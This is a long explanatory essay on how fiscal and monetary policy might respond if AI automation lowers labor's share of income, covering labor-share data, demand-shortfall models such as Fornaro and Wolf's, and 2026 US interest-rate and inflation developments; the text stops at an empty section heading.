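# Monetary and fiscal policy if AI sharply reduces income from work

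## What does it mean for AI to displace labor income, and how far has it happened?

Governments influence how much an economy spends mainly through fiscal and monetary policy. The treasury carries out fiscal policy within limits that the legislature sets. It collects taxes, pays for public services and benefits, and borrows the difference by selling bonds. The central bank carries out monetary policy. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets a short-term interest rate that influences the rates on mortgages and business loans. It also creates reserves, the money that commercial banks hold in their accounts at the central bank. Congress has told the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, but has not given it the power to tax or pay benefits.

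Monetary and fiscal policy developed in economies where most households live on wages, and artificial intelligence could weaken that arrangement. AI displaces labor income when a firm uses software for a task it used to pay a person to do, and the worker's pay goes instead to the firm's owners, to the company that supplies the software, or to customers through lower prices. The person may find other work at the same pay or better, so whether workers as a group lose income depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

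Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's goods and services by households, firms, government and foreigners. Potential output is what the economy would produce at full employment, and the output gap is actual output minus potential. Firms cut production and jobs when demand is below potential output, and prices rise faster when it is above. Nobody observes potential output directly, and estimates of it are poor. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary co-written by the economist Stephen Cecchetti, compares first estimates of the US output gap with current ones over 111 quarters. The average revision is 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign.

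The marginal propensity to consume is the share of an extra dollar of income that a household spends, so a family that spends 90 cents of it has a propensity of 0.9. Wage earners with few savings usually spend more of an extra dollar than wealthy shareholders do, so economists ask whether a shift of income toward capital would leave too little spending.

### Measuring the labor share

The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share. Two official US series measure the split, and they give different numbers for the same quarter.

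The broader measure divides employee compensation by gross domestic income, the sum of all income from production in the country. In principle, gross domestic income equals gross domestic product, about $33 trillion. The other half of it includes profit, rent, taxes on production, the earnings of the self-employed, and depreciation, which is the value that machines and buildings lose in a year. AI hardware ages fast. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that firms have historically written off computer chips over three years. An economy that owns more chips and fewer buildings has more depreciation, so compensation falls as a share of gross income even if the owners of capital end up no richer.

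The narrower series covers the nonfarm business sector. It omits general government, nonprofit institutions, private households, the armed forces and farms, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*. The two series also treat self-employment income differently. The income of a plumber who owns a van and tools combines pay for hours worked with a return on the equipment. The compensation series counts none of this as labor income, while the nonfarm business series assigns some of it to labor by a statistical rule.

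That rule matters because assumptions about businesses outside the corporate sector can change both the level and the trend of any labor share estimate, as the Tax Foundation's *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* points out. According to a 2016 article in the Monthly Labor Review, the labor share in nonfarm business stayed near 62 percent from 1950 to 2001 and then fell, and between a third and a half of that fall came from the way the Bureau treated the self-employed. The rest of the fall was real, since a version that leaves out self-employment income also holds steady until about 2001 and then drops.

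### When AI lowers the labor share

Whether more AI reduces workers' share of income depends on how easily firms can replace people with AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labor becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to capital. When σ is above one, economists call capital and labor gross substitutes.

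The standard production function with a constant elasticity makes the condition exact. Suppose firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output. Then

capital income ÷ labor income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the quantity of AI capital, L the quantity of labor and c a constant. An improvement in AI counts as more K. With σ above one the exponent is positive, so growth in AI capital relative to labor raises capital's part of income. With σ below one the exponent is negative and the labor share goes up, because the return on each unit of capital falls faster than the number of units grows.

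Take an economy with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60. AI capital quadruples, and the number of people at work stays the same. The formula gives these results, rounded:

| | Output | Labor income | Capital income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After, σ = 0.5 | 143 | 122 | 20 | 86% |
| After, σ = 1 | 174 | 104 | 70 | 60% |
| After, σ = 2 | 196 | 84 | 112 | 43% |

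When σ is 2, workers earn 40 percent more than before and all keep their jobs, but their share of total income falls by 17 percentage points because capital income almost triples.

The labor share can fall while wages rise and employment is full, and it can rise during mass unemployment. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* shows compensation rising from 49.5 percent in 1929 to 52.9 percent in 1932, while the Great Depression put millions out of work, because profits fell faster than payrolls.

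Extra capital never lowers the wage in this simple function, but it can in richer models. Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, treats AI as a separate input alongside ordinary capital and labor. AI takes over tasks that people did, which lowers the demand for labor, but it also cuts costs and expands output, which raises the demand for labor in the remaining tasks. Wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI passes a threshold that, in this model, lies well above standard empirical estimates. This is only partly reassuring, because the elasticity would presumably rise as AI systems go from helping with parts of a job to doing all of it.

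### The United States in late 2026

Compensation was 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year with a share below half since 1929, when the official series begins.

The decline has been uneven. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual figures are 53.0 percent for 2021, 51.7 for 2022, 51.5 for 2023, 51.4 for 2024 and 50.9 for 2025. The drop from 2021 to the third quarter of 2026 is 3.4 points, or about $1.1 trillion a year in a $33 trillion economy.

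The labor share in the nonfarm business sector has also fallen. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts it at 52.7 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 53.7 percent for the first quarter of 2026 and 63.9 percent for early 2000. The 2000 figure comes from an earlier edition of the data, so the eleven-point fall from then to the third quarter is approximate.

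Unemployment shows nothing comparable. The rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But it fell that month because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million over the year, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Economists quoted in the article disagree about what this means: Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy has run out of idle workers to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees little hiring and little dynamism.

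Pay has kept up with prices by one measure but not by another. Hourly wages rose 3 percent over the year to November, less than inflation of 3.7 percent. Hourly compensation, which adds benefits and bonuses, rose 0.7 percent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By either measure, real pay grew more slowly than output per hour, which rose 2.4 percent. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent over the year to the third quarter.

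### How much of this is AI?

Recent generative AI does not explain the long decline in labor's share of nonfarm business output, most of which happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Economists still disagree about how much of the decline is due to older forms of automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how business income is recorded, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). Even in the recent drop, 1.3 of the 3.4 points came between 2021 and 2022.

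The fall of 1.8 points since 2024 is more likely to be an effect of AI, because the timing fits. But timing is weak evidence, and much else counts against AI as the cause. Only 17 percent of US businesses told the Census Bureau in December 2025 that they used AI (cited in Barr), and many of those were still experimenting. Growth in output per hour picked up after 2023, before the boom in AI investment, so Money and Banking concludes that the new capital came too late to have caused the pickup.

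AI may also be lowering the labor share without displacing workers. AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to US growth by early 2026. Much of that spending becomes revenue for makers of chips and software, whose profits are large relative to their payrolls, so the labor share can fall even if the buyers keep all their staff. No aggregate series separates this effect from displacement.

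Studies of particular occupations address the question more directly, but their findings differ. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, as summarized by Money and Banking, find a 13 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Gimbel and co-authors find that the mix of occupations across the economy has stayed broadly stable. Both can be right, because workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. The 13 percent decline is also measured relative to other groups, so it is not a count of jobs lost. Simon and colleagues find that most of AI's effect so far has been to change what people do within the same job, which occupational statistics would miss.

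Barr judged in February 2026 that the research fitted gradual adoption, with AI behaving like earlier general-purpose technologies, better than what he calls a "jobless boom", though he did not rule the latter out. In a jobless boom, AI agents replace workers across many professions, layoffs soar, and over time a large share of the population becomes unemployable even as output surges. On the evidence to date, AI has probably hurt the job prospects of some young workers and may account for part of the fall in the labor share since 2024, but it has not yet displaced enough workers to show in total employment.

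### What economists expect by 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists between October 2025 and February 2026 about three scenarios for AI, and Money and Banking report the main results. In the slow scenario, AI remains an assistant in 2030. In the moderate scenario, it is a collaborator that can, for example, drive a car as well as a person. In the rapid scenario, it does years of research in days, outperforms administrative staff and can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI matched today's human workers on both cost and reliability. The economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14 percent.

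Their median forecast puts the labor share in 2030 several percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. Each point is worth about $330 billion a year in today's US economy. The compensation share has fallen by roughly as much since 2021, mostly for unexplained reasons, so we could not tell from another fall of that size alone which scenario had arrived.

The unemployment rate would be even less informative, because the economists expect it to differ little between the scenarios. They expect employment and labor force participation to change mostly over decades. Only a tiny part of the spread in their forecasts of economic growth in 2030 comes from disagreement about how capable AI will become, and about 50 times as much comes from disagreement about how a given level of capability would affect the economy.

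## Would a lower labor share leave too little spending?

If a shift of income from wages to profits reduces total spending and nothing else responds, firms sell less and so produce less, even though AI lets them produce more. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) work out under what conditions this happens and how large the effect could be.

### The Fornaro–Wolf model

The model economy has two groups. Workers, who make up nine-tenths of the population, own nothing and spend everything they earn. Capitalists, the richest tenth, own all the machines and software and do no paid work. They value both consumption and wealth for itself, and the richer they get, the more of any extra income they save. Earlier research by Mian, Straub and Sufi found that this description fits the saving of the richest 1 percent of Americans well.

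Production consists of many tasks, and buyers spend the same amount on each. Capital can do a fraction J of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Capital is cheaper than labor for the tasks it can do, so firms automate all of them. Competition keeps the price of each task equal to its cost. A fraction J of income therefore goes to capital and 1 − J goes to workers. An advance in AI raises J.

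Wages in dollars rise slowly when employment is above its full level and fall slowly when it is below. Because wages adjust slowly, the central bank can control the real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation), and unemployment can last. In the benchmark case, the central bank keeps the real rate where it was before AI advanced. The economy has no foreign trade, and the government neither spends nor borrows.

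Firms produce what they can sell, so output Y equals total spending:

Y = (1 − J)Y + C + I

The first term is workers' spending, which equals their income. C is capitalists' consumption and I is investment. Subtracting workers' spending from both sides leaves

JY = C + I

The left side is capital income, which has to equal what capitalists consume plus what firms invest. Wages drop out of the equation because every dollar firms pay workers comes back as sales.

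Capitalists' consumption depends on their wealth and on the interest rate. In the long run their wealth is JY/(r + δ), where r is the real interest rate and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. With r fixed, C depends only on JY. In the simplest version of the model, investment is constant, just enough to replace worn-out machines. In the fuller version, firms choose how much to invest, and they want a capital stock worth JY/(r + δ), so investment also depends only on JY.

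Both sides of the equation now contain JY and nothing else that can change. Consumption rises less than in proportion to wealth, so only one positive value of JY solves the equation. AI raises J, but it can't change JY, and output has to fall:

new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share

### How deep the slump is

Fornaro and Wolf raise the capital share from 0.40, roughly its US level, to 0.43. If output starts at 100, capital income is 40 both before and after, so output falls to 40 ÷ 0.43 = 93, a drop of about 7 percent. With full employment, the same technology would eventually raise output by 10 percent. The paper's parameter values also imply who does the spending in each case:

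| | Before | Slump | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| Workers' income and spending | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Capitalists' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |

Workers bear the whole loss in the slump. Their income falls by about 12 percent, while capitalists receive the same 40 as before.

Employment falls further than output. The capital already in place keeps running, so firms cut production by cutting labor:

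employment ÷ full employment = (output ÷ potential output)^(1 ÷ labor share)

Potential output here is what the existing capital and a fully employed workforce could produce. It can't be below 100 after automation, because firms automate a task only where capital is cheaper than labor. If it is exactly 100, employment is 0.93^(1/0.57) = 0.88 of its full level, so it ends at least 12 percent below full employment. With the paper's parameters and the old capital stock, potential output is 100.6 and the shortfall is 13 percent. The figure of 110 doesn't belong in this formula, because the economy can produce that much only with about a quarter more capital, which firms don't build in the slump.

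The slump reduces employment, but workers who keep their jobs earn about 1 percent more in real terms than before.

Fornaro and Wolf argue that policy may determine whether automation leads to a slump or a boom. In their model, a central bank that aims for full employment can produce the boom, though it may have to accept more inflation at first and may later run into the lower bound on interest rates. They do not predict a slump or call it the most likely outcome, and they describe their calibration as "highly speculative". They also study only automation. If AI speeds up science as well, the prospect of faster growth could raise investment and capitalists' consumption enough to increase demand.

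### Why firms automate anyway

Firms automate even though capital income as a whole doesn't rise in the slump. Each firm's sales depend on its own price and on total spending, and no single firm is large enough to affect total spending. Automating lets a firm cut its price and sell more. The wages it stops paying were also revenue for other firms, which bear almost all of the loss. Economists call a loss like this an aggregate-demand externality.

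Fornaro and Wolf show that when automation cuts costs only slightly, even the firms that automate can end up selling less, which they call a "paradox of productivity". This doesn't happen with their parameter values. The cost of a newly automated task falls by 23 percent, and the firms that automate sell about a fifth more units, while other firms sell 7 or 8 percent fewer.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models the problem as a game between the firms in one industry. In one of its examples, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30 and there are seven firms. A displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay elsewhere and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each automated task then saves its firm $70 and costs the industry $35 in sales, of which the automating firm bears only $5. Integration costs rise with each task automated,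 so each firm continues until the next task would cost $65 to integrate, which happens when it has automated 65 percent of its work. The seven firms' combined profit would be highest if each stopped at 35 percent. Workers and owners are both worse off at 65 percent than at 35, but a voluntary agreement to stop earlier would collapse because each firm profits from automating further whatever its rivals do.

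The result depends on what happens to the displaced workers. If they moved into better-paid jobs, one firm's automation would benefit the others, and because firms ignore that benefit, the industry would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses. They also find that falling wages, new competitors and spending by owners don't generally prevent excessive automation, and that more productive AI makes it worse because firms also automate to take customers from one another.

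But their model covers a single industry and has no interest rate. In its basic version, the industry's output never changes, and weaker demand only lowers prices. The model therefore explains why firms wouldn't hold back, but it offers little evidence on whether a whole economy's output would fall. That depends on what happens to the money owners save.

### An old argument

Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026), a newspaper column, compares today's fears to past "underconsumptionist" theories, such as those of the Marxist economist Rosa Luxemburg, in which an economy produces more than its people can afford to buy. The writer Martin Ford applied the idea to automation in a 2009 book and again in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013). He argued that as machines take over jobs, most consumers lose the income that keeps demand up.

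The argument reached stock market investors in February 2026 through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, which its writers call "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment is 10.2 percent in June 2028 and the S&P 500 is down 38 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, explains that the writers use "Ghost GDP" to mean output that benefits the owners of computing power but never circulates among consumers.

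Taken literally, Ghost GDP is impossible, because output can't soar while demand collapses. *2026 global intelligence crisis*, a reply from the trading firm Citadel Securities, points out that if measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have risen too. This doesn't rule out the slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where output and spending both fall to 93. Citadel Securities also says that a lasting contraction would require labor income to fall without investment, government transfers or foreign demand making up for it. All three would add to the right side of JY = C + I. In the Fornaro–Wolf slump, the fixed interest rate holds investment down, and the model leaves out transfers and foreign demand.

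### A more extreme case

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Once machines do both the fishing and the harvesting, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items, although its machines could produce 10,000.

The formal version is a multiplier:

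Y = B ÷ (1 − m)

B is baseline spending, the part that doesn't depend on income, and m is the average marginal propensity to consume. Workers spend 90 percent of any extra income and owners spend 20 percent. With a labor share of 60 percent, m is 0.62, and baseline spending of 38 gives an output of 100. Imas then cuts the labor share to 5 percent, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 52.

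The result depends on a very large fall in the labor share. With a fall from 60 to 57 percent, as in Fornaro and Wolf's example, the same rise in baseline spending would leave output almost exactly at 100. The simple version also has no investment, so whatever owners save goes unspent. Imas adds investment in a second version, where investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. If interest rates can't fall far enough for that to happen, output drops to about 37.

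Imas concludes that AI will probably not shrink the economy, because the labor share is unlikely to fall far enough, fast enough to do so, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would probably act before output fell. But he expects weak demand to keep growth below many forecasts. He found no discussion of a demand collapse in the economics papers behind those forecasts.

Imas also describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy by leaving too little saving. Young workers' savings pay for the capital stock, so when software lowers their wages, the economy invests less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point, while the capital stock shrinks by 65 percent. More consumer spending would not help in this model. Whether a falling labor share leaves too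 little spending or too little saving depends on who saves, and in the United States the rich do much of the saving.

### What could fill the gap

**Investment.** Critics of the slump story say that someone borrows what owners save and uses it to build things. They are rejecting the assumption of a fixed interest rate. In the full-employment column of the table, investment rises from 29 to 36 and supplies most of the extra demand. It can stay at 36 permanently because the larger capital stock wears out at 15 percent a year and has to be replaced. But this higher investment requires a real interest rate almost one percentage point lower than before, and firms that expect to sell what they make.

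Many models of automation assume this adjustment. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) keeps output at its potential and assumes that all saving is invested. Demand can't fall short in such a model, however far the labor share falls, so its results are not evidence that a shortfall won't occur.

**Falling prices.** Wages buy more when goods get cheaper, as Citadel Securities and Reuters both argue. But in Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms pass every cost saving on to customers and a slump still occurs. Lower prices help people who still have an income to spend, but they don't by themselves change workers' share of total income. They would prevent a spending shortfall only if they led people to spend a larger part of their income, or if prices fell so far relative to wages that the labor share held up. Firms with market power would keep part of the saving as profit, which makes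 that less likely.

When AI raises profits, shareholders' stock-market wealth grows, and they spend some of the gain. The model also includes this effect, but it is small because capitalists spend only about one cent of each extra dollar of wealth. If output stayed at 100 while the capital share rose to 43 percent, their wealth would grow by about 15 and their consumption by 0.15, while workers' spending would fall by 3. Wealth would have to rise by more than 150 percent to offset that fall.

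Share prices can rise much faster than current profits, though, and the model rules that out. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, thinks stock-market gains have so far supported US spending more than AI investment has, but that they are also the more fragile support. A fall in share prices would remove that spending just as households with little wealth were losing wages.

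**Luxury spending.** Citadel Securities notes that Keynes predicted in 1930 that rising productivity would bring a 15-hour week. Productivity rose as he expected, but people wanted more and better goods instead of leisure. This is a good objection to Imas's island, where owners want no more goods. It is weaker against Fornaro and Wolf, whose capitalists always want both more consumption and more wealth. To close the gap with no extra investment, those capitalists would have to consume about 30 percent more, spending every dollar of their additional income. Evidence on saving by rich Americans makes that improbable.

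**Displacement may be limited.** Citadel Securities also argues that replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more computing power than is in use today. Rising demand for computing power would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. If this is right, capital is not always the cheaper choice where it can do the work, so the labor share falls less and the demand problem is smaller. The firm's evidence that displacement had not begun, such as an 11 percent rise in job postings for software engineers, dates from early 2026. It shows how fast firms were adopting AI then, but doesn't establish how far they will go.

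### Does history settle it?

Reuters points out that technology shocks have historically raised GDP. The objection is serious, but most of that history doesn't test the theory. When machines replaced farm workers and telephone operators, people found work in other industries and the US labor share held steady for decades, so the model predicts no slump in those decades.

The years since 2000 are a better test, because the capital share in nonfarm business has risen from about 36 percent to about 47. Fornaro and Wolf's formula implies that this rise would lower output by almost a quarter, but the US economy grew, and unemployment was still low in late 2026. If such a large gap existed, other sources of demand must have filled it. Much lower interest rates for most of the period and heavy government borrowing are obvious candidates, and neither was automatic. This is strong evidence that a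 slump isn't inevitable, but it can't show what would have happened if policy had not responded.

Britain's early industrialization is also a mixed precedent. Lichtenberg recounts that output per person grew for decades while wages stagnated, a period now known as Engels' pause. Total demand was evidently enough for growth to continue, but workers gained little from it.

In newer models, both can happen at once. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) replaces the two groups with households that differ in skill and wealth. When automation raises productivity strongly, total consumption rises, but low-skilled households with few assets consume less than they would have without automation. Fornaro and Wolf cite a 2026 paper by Hyunjoon Lim as a variant of their argument. Lim studies automation and demand in a model where unequal households hold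 two kinds of asset. Such models usually separate savings people can spend at once from savings they can't easily reach. The distinction matters because a family may own a house and still have to cut spending as soon as it loses a paycheck.

### How a demand shortfall would look in the data

A shortfall in spending would not show up in productivity figures. In the Fornaro–Wolf slump, output per worker rises by about 7 percent because employment falls more than output. At full employment, it rises by 10 percent. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws a similar distinction from US history. In the late 1990s, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year from a norm of 3. After the 2009 recession, productivity rose because labor input fell faster than output. CSIS finds that recent productivity growth looks more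 like the growth after the 2009 recession. That is consistent with weak demand but doesn't prove it, since labor input also grows slowly when the labor force shrinks, as it did in the United States over the past year.

Total capital income is more informative than the capital share, which is 43 percent both in the slump and at full employment. Total capital income stays flat in the slump but rises by about 18 percent at full employment. The recent jump in US corporate profits is therefore hard to reconcile with a general shortage of customers. Current inflation also suggests that demand is adequate, but this evidence is weaker because automation can temporarily raise prices even when the labor market is weak.

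Estimates of the output gap would show a large shortfall but could miss a small one. In the slump, output is 7.5 percent below what the existing capital could produce. A shortfall of one percent is smaller than the average error in first estimates of the US gap, so it could go unnoticed for years. The gap also understates the damage, because weak sales discourage investment, which lowers potential output. Output in the slump is 15 percent below what it would have been had the economy stayed at full employment.

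Where jobs disappear also matters. Losses confined to industries that use a lot of AI would point to displacement, while losses that spread to industries that use little would suggest that displaced workers are spending less. Reuters reports that industries with above-average use of AI account for a third of the rise in US joblessness since 2022. The rest came from industries that use it less, but high interest rates could also have caused that. Stronger evidence would be falling sales at restaurants, hairdressers and repair shops in the cities where AI has cut the most office jobs, relative to cities where it has cut few.

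## How far can interest-rate cuts go?

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, a central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates far enough. But early automation can raise inflation, and rate cuts could add to it. Later, the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below the lowest rate the central bank can set.

### How a rate cut raises spending

Because wages and prices adjust slowly, a cut in the central bank's short-term rate also lowers the real interest rate. Saving earns less and borrowing costs less, so households bring purchases forward and firms go ahead with projects that would have lost money at the old rate. The people those firms hire spend their wages, which adds further to demand.

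The natural rate of interest, often written R*, is the real rate at which the economy is at full employment with stable inflation. A real rate of 1 percent stimulates spending if the natural rate is 2 percent and restrains it if the natural rate is zero. The New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, uses a standard equation for this, which in simplified form is

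output gap now = expected output gap next year − b × (real rate + spread − natural rate)

The spread is the extra margin that lenders charge when credit is tighter than usual, and b measures how strongly spending responds. If the central bank cuts its rate by one percentage point and nervous lenders add one point to their margins, borrowers pay the same rate as before. Next year's gap depends in turn on the gap the year after, so a cut that people expect to last four years has about four times the effect of a one-year cut.

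In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers neither save nor borrow, so an interest-rate cut helps them only indirectly, when firms hire. The cut works mainly through investment. Lowering the real rate by one percentage point reduces the yearly cost of owning capital (interest plus depreciation) from 20.5 to 19.5 percent of its value, so firms want 5 percent more capital even before their sales improve.

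AI could also raise or lower b, and Lenzu gives arguments for both. Better credit scoring would let more households borrow, which would make rate cuts more powerful. But people who fear for their jobs save more whatever the interest rate, which weakens the response to rate cuts, as does a shift of income toward the rich.

### Why early automation can raise prices

By definition, the average real wage equals the labor share times output per worker. Automation lowers the labor share because people do fewer of the tasks (the displacement effect), but it also raises output per worker (the productivity effect). If the displacement effect is larger, firms will employ everyone only at a lower real wage.

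Employers rarely cut dollar wages, so the real wage has to fall through higher prices. The table uses Fornaro and Wolf's parameters and assumes that the labor share drops from 60 to 57 percent all at once, dollar wages don't change, and the central bank keeps everyone employed.

| | Labor share | Output per worker | Real wage | Price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
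| Just after automation | 57% | 100.6 | 95.6 | 104.6 |
| After firms have built more capital | 57% | 110 | 104.5 | 95.7 |

Prices rise at first because capital is scarce. More tasks need machines and computing power, but firms haven't had time to add capacity, so the rental price of capital goes up by 8 percent and firms raise their own prices to cover it. Output per worker would have had to jump by more than 5 percent immediately to prevent this inflation. The automation most likely to cause inflation is what the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call "so-so technology", which replaces workers without raising productivity much.

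In the paper's main simulation, automation arrives over several years, and inflation is about two percentage points above target in the first year. It later drops slightly below target as the capital stock grows. A central bank that allowed no rise in inflation would have to keep interest rates high during the first phase, and the paper's equations imply that employment would be about 4 percent below its full level in the first year. This trade-off is temporary, but workers lose at first under either policy, because their pay buys less even if the central bank maintains full employment.

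Lenzu describes other ways AI could raise prices before it lowers them. Firms that adopt it have to retrain staff, clean up data and redesign how they work, which can reduce output for a while. Companies also spend on AI before they see the gains. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending was up more than 65 percent from a year earlier at five large technology companies, compared with 9 percent for the rest of the S&P 500. Much of this money went into data centers whose payoff was still uncertain.

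Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, had argued the opposite in a newspaper article the previous November. He wrote that AI "will be a significant disinflationary force" because it raises productivity. The last row of the table supports him, and the disagreement is mostly about how soon AI lowers inflation. Lenzu cites a model by Aldasoro and colleagues in which an unexpected productivity gain lowers inflation at once, while an expected one raises it first because people start spending early. People have been expecting large gains from AI for several years, so the second case seems closer to the present.

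Some of the productivity evidence may also be misleading. According to Lenzu, most studies of firms that adopt AI measure sales rather than physical output, so a firm that uses AI to charge higher prices can look more productive. Early evidence suggests that firms use AI more in marketing and customer support than in production.

### US interest rates in 2026

In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its target interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, the first increase since July 2023. All 12 voting members agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026). Officials expected inflation of 3.7 percent for 2026 and 2.3 percent for 2027, against a target of 2 percent. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The Fed just delivered a unanimous rate hike* that they foresaw no cuts through 2027.

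The Fed did not change its rate in October, but core inflation, which excludes food and energy, rose to 3.3 percent that month from 3.1 percent in September on the Fed's preferred measure. On December 7, ABC News' *Fed interest rate hike anticipated with inflation remaining stubbornly persistent* (2026) described a second rate increase, to about 4.1 percent, as nearly certain to come that week.

It is unclear how much of this inflation comes from AI. ABC News mentions fuel prices, which the Iran war pushed up, and the cost of the computer chips that data centers need. Expensive chips fit the mechanism in the table, but an ordinary investment boom would also raise chip prices. Falling real wages would be better evidence of displacement, but real wages have fallen by only one of the two official measures of pay.

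It is also unclear whether the current rate restrains spending. The real rate is about 0.6 percent if people expect inflation to stay at 3.3 percent, and about 1.6 percent if they share the Fed's inflation forecast for 2027. One widely used estimate of the natural rate, about 1 percent, lies between the two.

### The natural rate may rise and then fall

Fornaro and Wolf find that AI raises the natural rate at first. Firms invest heavily to automate, so it takes a higher interest rate to keep total spending in line with what the economy can produce. Once firms have the capital they want, investment growth slows, workers' lower share of income holds back consumption, and the natural rate falls below its starting point. In the main simulation, the return on capital consistent with full employment ends at 4.7 percent, down from 5.5 percent. If firms can build capital only slowly, the initial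 rise may not happen.

Fed governor Lisa Cook (2026), in *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel*, described much the same path in February. She thought AI investment might already have raised the natural rate above its pre-pandemic level, but that this could reverse as the productivity gains arrive or if well-off consumers receive a larger share of income.

Barr gives more weight to the forces that would raise the natural rate. He expects firms to want more capital and households to save less because they expect higher pay, and he modestly raised his long-run estimate of the natural rate in 2025. He concludes that the AI boom is unlikely to justify lowering interest rates. But the argument about saving assumes that households expect AI to raise their wages. If they expect it to take their jobs, they will save more.

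In the United States, the labor share and the natural rate of interest have fallen together. Sophia Cho and John Williams, the New York Fed's president, studied both from 1970 to 2025 in *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). Between 1970 and 2000, the labor share in nonfarm business was 60 to 65 percent and the estimated natural rate was 2.5 to 4 percent. In recent years, the labor share has been about 55 percent and the estimated natural rate about 1 percent.

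The natural rate and the labor share could look related just because both drift downward, so Cho and Williams tested whether they return to a stable relationship after moving apart, and found that they do. In the long run, a natural rate one percentage point lower goes with a labor share about 2.5 percentage points lower. When the two move out of line, the labor share adjusts to close half the gap in about nine months. The estimate changes little if the sample stops in 2005, before the financial crisis.

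Fornaro and Wolf cite this result as consistent with their model, but it doesn't show that a lower labor share causes a lower natural rate. Cho and Williams estimate how the labor share follows the natural rate, and they think common causes such as slower growth and longer lives may drive both. They add that faster growth may raise both. If AI speeds up growth while displacing workers, the two could stop moving together, and the past correlation would be a poor guide.

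**The rise since 2020.** Other estimates suggest that the natural rate and the labor share have already stopped moving together. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many measures of the natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. The labor share fell over the same years, although the relationship that Cho and Williams found implies that it should have risen. Cho and Williams's own measure of the natural rate shows no comparable increase, so part of the conflict may come from how economists estimate the rate.

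Christensen and Rudebusch tested whether AI explains the rise in the natural rate since 2020. They took four daily estimates of the rate from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds and added up how much each one moved in the three days around 26 major AI releases, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, when they should have risen if investors thought AI would push up interest rates in the long run. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and most of the rise remains unexplained.

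This is evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that AI has already raised the long-run natural rate. The AI windows contain only 75 trading days, and investors also learn about AI from company earnings and from using it. The estimates describe the short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, so a fall would fit Fornaro and Wolf's later phase, after the investment boom. It would also fit Warsh's view that AI lowers inflation and so allows lower rates, or a rise in saving by people who are unsure how AI will affect them. Christensen and Rudebusch couldn't tell these explanations apart.

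### When the central bank runs out of room

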